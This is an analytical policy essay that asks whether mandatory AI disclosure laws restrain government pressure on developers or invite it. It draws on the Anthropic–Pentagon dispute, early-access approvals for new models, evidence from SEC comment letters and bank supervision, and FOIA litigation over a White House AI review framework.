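On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision.

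As of early December 2026, the exclusion under the 2018 act still stands. In practice, the rulings leave much the same situation that MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described in April. Anthropic can't sell to the Pentagon, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work. Other agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may use it for their other customers.

### Why publicity did not end the pressure

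Both sides' positions were public well before the ultimatum. Hegseth issued a memo on January 9 requiring "any lawful use" terms in all the Pentagon's AI contracts. Amodei set out his objections in an essay and a newspaper interview, and reporters described the negotiations. Officials didn't need to know anything about Claude that its customers didn't know. By the publication test, their leverage was purchasing power backed by the threat of a legal order, and the case counts against the claim that publicity alone removes a government's leverage.

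Lin thought that publicity helped cause the punishment. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the disagreement became public, and Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. A report that every developer must publish by law would probably annoy officials less than an essay by one chief executive.

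This dispute is an imperfect test of a disclosure law, which would make developers publish facts about capabilities and incidents, not their negotiating positions. But disclosing facts about Claude probably would not have changed the outcome, because the Pentagon had tested the models itself and used them for two years.

Despite the pressure, Anthropic did not agree to the two terms Hegseth wanted. Lin read one of the government's filings as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting on February 27. If that reading is right, the threat was badly designed, because a company has little reason to give in if it will be penalized anyway.

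Other companies may have learned more from the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. One of them, CCIA, later objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had made more kinds of conduct count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of where they stood. Anthropic's petition for rehearing makes a similar point about companies that refuse Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

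Congress could deal with this directly. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of Lin's July hearing, mentions a defense bill that would stop the government from designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Such a rule would remove a penalty, which a disclosure law cannot do.

### What the business is worth to each side

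The contract itself gave the government little leverage. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That would be about 20% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold for a large developer, but 1% for one with $10 billion in revenue. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which implies revenue of at least $2 billion. The contract was therefore at most 5% of Anthropic's revenue, and probably much less.

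The blacklisting put at least twenty times the contract's annual value at risk, because it also affected Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It made this estimate as a litigant and assumed that all the measures would take effect. Without the contractor ban and the president's order, the loss should be much smaller. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen in the meantime. Lin replied that her injunction had been protecting the company.

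The effect on a developer's reputation is harder to estimate. A customer with no government business might avoid a supplier that the Pentagon calls a security risk, or admire it for refusing. Either way, a developer with many private buyers can afford to turn down a government contract, while one that sells mainly to the military usually can't.

The state also needs the developers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead in advanced models. A government that refuses to buy from one of them gives up one of its three best suppliers. Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude and expected Anthropic to keep providing it in the meantime.

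In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. The NSA is part of the department that had blacklisted the company. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on Mythos. A developer with a model that the state can't get elsewhere evidently has some leverage of its own.

A developer's leverage over the government depends partly on its rivals. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised its concerns. If all three leading developers had insisted on the same two restrictions, he would have had to accept them, settle for a weaker model or compel one of the companies by law. Once OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon, Anthropic's refusal did much less harm to the military.

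### Choosing who gets a model first

Early access gives officials influence over a developer's sales even if the government buys nothing, because they can help choose the developer's trusted partners. For example, officials approved Anthropic's list of partners for Mythos.

On June 26, two weeks after the export-control order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was starting the release of GPT-5.6 with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". It had already shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

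The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank very critical of the administration, calls this a licensing system in all but name and is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI probably had, but that doesn't prove it acted out of fear. It might also have shared the officials' concerns or wanted their goodwill.

A short delay can cost a developer more than a lost contract. Take the invented model from the discussion of export controls, which earns $20 million a day, and suppose that trusted partners account for a tenth of that. If only the partners can use it for 12 days, the time between OpenAI's preview and the reported clearance, the developer forgoes:

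12 × $18 million = $216 million

This is slightly more than the maximum value of Anthropic's two-year Pentagon contract. The true loss would be lower if customers waited and higher if they signed with a rival.

The publication test gives a less clear answer for GPT-5.6 than for the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI announced the model and the government's request on the same day, and most customers still had to wait, which suggests that secrecy about the model did not keep the restriction in place. But officials had made the request earlier, when they had seen the model's capabilities and the public had not. If OpenAI had been required to publish its test results before the request, outside experts might have questioned the need for a delay, and OpenAI would have found it easier to refuse.

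Officials who influence the list of partners also gain leverage over the partners. A bank may want a model that is good at finding software flaws so that it can repair its systems before attackers get the same model. It then has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever can veto its place on the list. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that lets the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, have a new model before an election, or that holds back one company's model while a competitor releases its own. It notes that these hypothetical abuses could happen in secret.

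A law that made developers publish the names of their trusted partners would expose the most blatant favoritism. It would not stop an official from objecting to a name, and the list would not show who had been left off. The selection criteria, which Protect Democracy is suing to obtain, would be more useful to developers, because without them a developer can't tell whether an official who objects to a customer is applying a rule or asking for a favor.

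## Whether publicity restrains government power or invites it

A disclosure law cannot take away a government's export controls, contracts or clearances, but its defenders can argue that it makes these powers riskier to misuse. An official who singles out a company for a bad reason might lose in court, face hostile questions from a legislature, or find that the company's customers ignore the government's warnings. However, publicity can also give officials a new reason to act.

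### How a public record could raise the cost

A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. To detect it, a judge needs something to compare with the stated reason. If an agency says it restricted a model for being unusually dangerous, a judge can use published test results to check whether the agency left equally dangerous rival models alone. The results cannot show whether officials believed what they said, because evidence of that comes from the officials' own conduct.

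In the Pentagon dispute, the officials' conduct undermined their case. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), Judge Rita Lin noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". She thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its own software. She had already said at a July hearing that the record had "gotten worse for the government" after the release of emails between Anthropic's chief executive and the Pentagon official who negotiated with him. The emails came out through the lawsuit, and a law requiring Anthropic to report on its models' capabilities would not have produced them.

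Evidence of pretext can matter even for export controls, because a company can still argue that an order unconstitutionally punished it for its speech. If the company wins, the order is cancelled, but the officials rarely face personal consequences, and the company may already have lost months of business.

Legislators need to know enough to ask a precise question. In August 2026, a group of senators asked the administration to clarify its current policy within 30 days. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, so that at least part of the reply could be quoted in public. It also asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set by statute.

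Congress can also press officials to disclose information when they need something from it. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under Order 14409. It depends on legal protections for companies that share information, which were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended them. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, a senior official admitted at the launch that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The need for an extension gave Congress an opening to demand disclosure of the program's terms in return, which no developer's report would have done.

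Customers and investors restrain officials less directly. A hospital that learns from public disclosures that a model is no riskier than its rivals may keep using it after the government calls its developer a security risk. The developer then loses less by refusing an official's demand. This only works while customers are free to keep buying. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June to comply with the export order, customers could not keep buying it, whatever they thought of the government's reasons.

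### The SEC's letters to companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, reviews every public company's filings at least once every three years. Its staff write to the company when something is unclear or looks wrong. Outsiders once had to file a Freedom of Information Act request to see these comment letters. In June 2004 the SEC announced that it would publish them, along with the companies' replies, for filings made after August 1 of that year. The first batch came out in May 2005. The SEC initially waited 45 days after finishing a review to publish the letters, and cut the wait to 20 days in 2012.

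In a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Miguel Duro, Jonas Heese and Gaizka Ormazabal describe a study of the change. They measured how strongly share prices reacted to a company's earnings announcements in the 360 days before and the 360 days after a review began. A stronger reaction suggests that investors found the figures more informative. They then compared private reviews with those the SEC published. IESE Insight's *The supervision of listed companies* gives the sample as 3,292 private and 7,923 public reviews between 1998 and 2013.

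The reaction was about 10% stronger after public reviews, but the researchers found no substantive change after private ones. The effect was larger in companies with institutional shareholders that monitor them closely. The SEC's questions therefore seem to have had little influence until investors could read them, which is some evidence against the view that regulators draw their power mainly from secrecy. But the questions were about filings that investors already had, so the staff seldom held the kind of damaging secret that an AI developer might report in confidence.

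Publication also seems to have reduced favoritism. Hutton, Shu and Zheng (2020), in *Regulatory Transparency and the Alignment of Private and Public Enforcement*, examined about 54,000 company-years from 1997 to 2015. Companies that gave more money to politicians through political action committees were less likely to receive a comment letter before the change, but more likely to receive one afterwards. They also found that the SEC became 12.9% more likely to write to companies that later had to correct their accounts.

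This is the closest real evidence for the hope in *AI 2040* that open records would expose a biased regulator. The SEC kept all its legal powers but seems to have used them more evenly. The reversal is slightly odd, since staff who had only stopped favoring donors would have treated them like everyone else. Officials who know outsiders are watching may also want to look independent.

A 2002 law that introduced the three-year review rule makes the comparison harder. The share of company-years with a letter had already risen from 8.9% to 20.7% before publication began, and it later reached 32.2%. Hutton and colleagues therefore looked at 2002 to 2004 separately, and found that the SEC's treatment of donors and of companies with doubtful accounts changed only after publication. They also found that the overlap between companies sued by shareholders and companies sent SEC letters grew, while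 the overlap between sued companies and those under confidential SEC investigation did not change. The comparison with confidential investigations supports the view that publication caused the growing overlap between lawsuits and letters, but it does not test the result about donors.

Rui Guo and Xiaoli Tian studied the staff's effort directly, using logs of the documents SEC employees opened in the agency's database. They report in Duke University's *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators’ Effort* (2024) that staff opened more filings, and a larger share of the documents in each, once the letters were public. They had thought staff might instead do less, either going easier on companies to avoid a public confrontation or leaving the work to investors. Duro and colleagues found that the published letters were shorter and covered fewer topics, even though the SEC had relatively more people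 supervising companies. The staff may have read more and written less, or become more careful about what they put in writing.

### Bank supervision

American bank regulators keep their examiners' ratings and reports on individual banks confidential, and a bank may not publish its own. Since 1989, however, regulators have had to publish formal enforcement orders, which require a bank to fix serious problems. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that after the change, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on warning signs the public could also see. They acted earlier and more often in counties where more people read newspapers.

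A likely explanation is that supervisors did not want to be caught ignoring a problem that local readers could recognize. AI regulators might react the same way. If a developer's published report shows a dangerous capability and the agency does nothing, then after an accident everyone will know the agency had been warned. Publicity would then lead to earlier and more frequent intervention, some of it unnecessary. The bank orders also became longer, more complex and fuller of standard phrases, so readers may have learned less from each one than its length suggested.

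Publication made the orders more damaging to banks. According to a 2020 version of the study in Chicago Booth's *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, a digest of research on several subjects, banks that received an order after the change were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks that had received one before it, as depositors withdrew their money. They also failed nearly nine months sooner. Congress passed the 1989 law during a banking crisis, and the law changed much more than disclosure, so comparing the two periods may exaggerate the effect of publication.

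The depositors took the regulator's order as a warning and left rather than resisting it, and their departure added to the penalty. An AI developer's customers would probably react less sharply, since switching models takes work and few of them stand to lose their savings. But a published government finding against a model could easily frighten more customers than it angered, which would give the developer a stronger reason to settle with officials before publication.

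Stress tests estimate how much a large bank would lose in a severe recession. The US Federal Reserve first published results for named banks in 2009 and now does so every year, and IESE Insight notes that European results are public too. The Fed uses the results to help set how much capital each large bank must hold, and it has kept that power while publishing them. For years, though, it withheld many details of its models, so banks could see their own and their rivals' scores but could not fully work out how the Fed had arrived at them. In October 2025, ten months after banking groups sued over this secrecy, the Fed proposed to publish the models. Developers under Order 14409 may know less than the banks did, because they have no right to see their own scores.

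Publicity made the regulators more active, more influential over the companies they regulated and, in the SEC's case, probably less partial. None of the evidence suggests that it weakened them. The evidence also concerns a different kind of disclosure from the one SB 53 requires. Listed companies already published accounts and banks already published financial data, but now the public could also see what regulators did with the information.

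### When disclosure prompts the state to act

The Mythos announcement is the clearest AI case of publicity leading to state action. In April 2026 Anthropic described a large advance in the model's cyber abilities before releasing it. The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day and resisted most new rules. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were the catalyst for the administration's change of direction. On May 11 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to President Trump to praise a reported plan to screen models before release. The group argued that Mythos showed why voluntary oversight led by developers was no longer enough.

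Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) recount in *New AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly withdrew an earlier version of the order after technology executives had gathered for the signing. Trump signed the final version a few weeks later, on June 2.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to publication. Officials could have learned about Mythos's abilities from Anthropic in private, and the NSA was reportedly using the model by April, so officials might have written much the same order without a public announcement. But the announcement added political demand, because advocates could cite Mythos by name and officials could defend a change of policy without revealing secrets. In the earlier numerical example, a modest rise in the chance of an order was enough to leave the developer more exposed, and a rise of that size seems quite plausible here.

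A public announcement had thus helped to create a confidential review in which officials learn things that the public doesn't.

Published statements also give enforcers something to check. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, and it penalizes large developers that violate their own published frameworks. Suppose a company states in its framework that it monitors all its internal AI agents, but mentions a gap in its confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the attorney general saw both, he could offer not to sue if the company delayed a release. This leverage is partly informational, because only officials would know about the contradiction, and it exists only because the company had to publish the first statement. To reduce this risk, a cautious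 developer would write a vaguer framework.

Investors can use published material as well. Hutton and colleagues found that judges dismissed fewer shareholder lawsuits, and companies paid larger settlements, when plaintiffs sued after the relevant SEC letters came out. This is becoming relevant to AI developers because two of the leading companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to reports cited in Protect Democracy's complaint. SEC staff will then review what those companies tell investors about the risks of their models. The agency has already penalized false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of it.

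Foreign governments read the same documents. In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about intrusions that both companies had already described in public. Publication in the United States therefore ends Washington's exclusive knowledge partly by informing other governments, some of which have compulsory powers of their own. Suppose a foreign order would cost a developer $400 million, and publication raises the chance of one from zero to 10%. The developer's expected loss from foreign orders rises by $40 million, which offsets two-thirds of the $60 million threat that publication removed in the numerical example.

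A developer can gain from this too. A British or European testing institute that knows a model's capabilities can contradict an American official who exaggerates the danger, and an administration would find the institute harder to dismiss than the company.

### What the government has refused to publish

Developers cannot publish what officials discussed among themselves or the rules they used to make decisions. Several groups have therefore tried to get this information from the federal government.

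On August 7, before it sued, Protect Democracy asked the four agencies for records about the review framework and GOLD EAGLE. Its complaint argues that secrecy removes each restraint, because Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen and "courts cannot review action they cannot identify." Companies left out of the program cannot learn why. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a statement by the group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, who added that secrecy encourages corruption and lets avoidable mistakes go unnoticed.

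On September 9, 28 organizations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked the president to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led their letter. The signers accept that the government may need to withhold some passages for confidentiality or national security, but they insist on seeing the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warn that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions.

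Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made a similar distinction in remarks that the Daily Signal published in August. He thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. The distinction is sensible because an attacker would gain little from knowing a rule about who may object to a trusted partner.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the first records in mid-September, 132 pages with nearly all the text blacked out. Marcus could learn little from them except the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories. The Information reported that the government refused to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

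That refusal came on October 30, when the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the office withheld all 60 pages of records it had found, said it could not release any part of them, and gave its grounds in an index.

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds given |
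|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

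The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official had conceded that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified some or all of it since, or the official may have been wrong. The privilege claim also looks doubtful for the framework, because courts generally let agencies withhold discussions that lead up to a decision, but not final rules that they apply to others. The privilege claim is stronger for the draft order, which the government cited as its only record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

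Even without their contents, the messages about trusted partners indicate that approving a developer's early customers had become routine government work. Officials sent 28 in 84 days, an average of one every three days. The earliest is dated the day before Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again and OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, so a law could require developers to publish those names, but it could not make developers explain why officials had approved one customer and not another.

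Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by November 6. Three months after the original request, the public had received no usable text of the framework.

### A duty on governments to publish

The Freedom of Information Act is slow because somebody has to request a record, agencies can claim exemptions, and a court may have to decide each claim. Congress could instead list the records an agency must publish and set a deadline. The SEC's experience suggests that automatic publication makes a difference. Outsiders could already request the agency's comment letters before 2004, but officials' behavior changed after it began publishing all of them.

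A legal duty to disclose can survive an administration that dislikes it. Congress required the White House budget office to post its apportionments, the binding decisions about how quickly agencies may spend their money. The office took the database down in March 2025, and two nonprofits, Protect Democracy and CREW, sued (FindLaw). In July a judge ordered the office to restore the database, and it was online again in August. The public lost access for nearly five months, but the court could enforce a specific legal duty without deciding whether each document was too sensitive to release.

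An AI version could require agencies to publish every request to delay, restrict or change a model, along with its legal authority, reasons and outcome. The table shows which records would weaken which kinds of leverage.

| Record | Who could publish it | Leverage it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| A model's capabilities and incidents | Developer | Threats to reveal them |
| A request to delay a release | Developer or agency | Private pressure on one company |
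| The reasons and evidence behind the request | Agency | Claims that nobody else can check |
| Several developers' scores on one government test | Agency | Comparisons that only officials can make |
| Criteria for approving trusted partners | Agency | Favors and threats over early access |

Developers can sometimes publish a government request themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. But a company that needs officials' goodwill has a reason to keep quiet, and the confidentiality terms of the federal review might forbid it from disclosing the request. A legal duty to report requests would give the company an excuse to disclose them. The company's reports would still omit whatever officials had not told it, including how they had treated its competitors.

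The publication deadline matters because developers release new models so often. In the earlier example, a developer releases a model every 60 days and gives the government each one 30 days in advance. If an agency published its requests within 20 days of a release, as the SEC does after a review, outsiders could read them at least 10 days before the government received the next model. With the SEC's original 45-day wait, the next review would already be half over when the requests were published.

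Officials would adapt to a disclosure duty, perhaps by telephoning instead of writing. The duty would therefore have to cover spoken requests too, which are hard to prove if neither side wants to report them. Officials might also give reasons as uninformative as the standard phrases in the bank orders. If the real reason is classified, readers would get at best a summary.

Publication also would not stop an official from using knowledge of how long a developer could withstand a delay, or from withholding a contract for an openly stated reason. It would sometimes make pressure more effective, as it did for the bank regulators, because customers would take a published request as a sign that the model was dangerous.

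California could require its own Office of Emergency Services to publish what it asks of developers, but no state legislature can make the White House or the Commerce Department publish anything. That would take either an act of Congress, which a president who preferred secrecy could veto, or a president willing to give up the secrecy.
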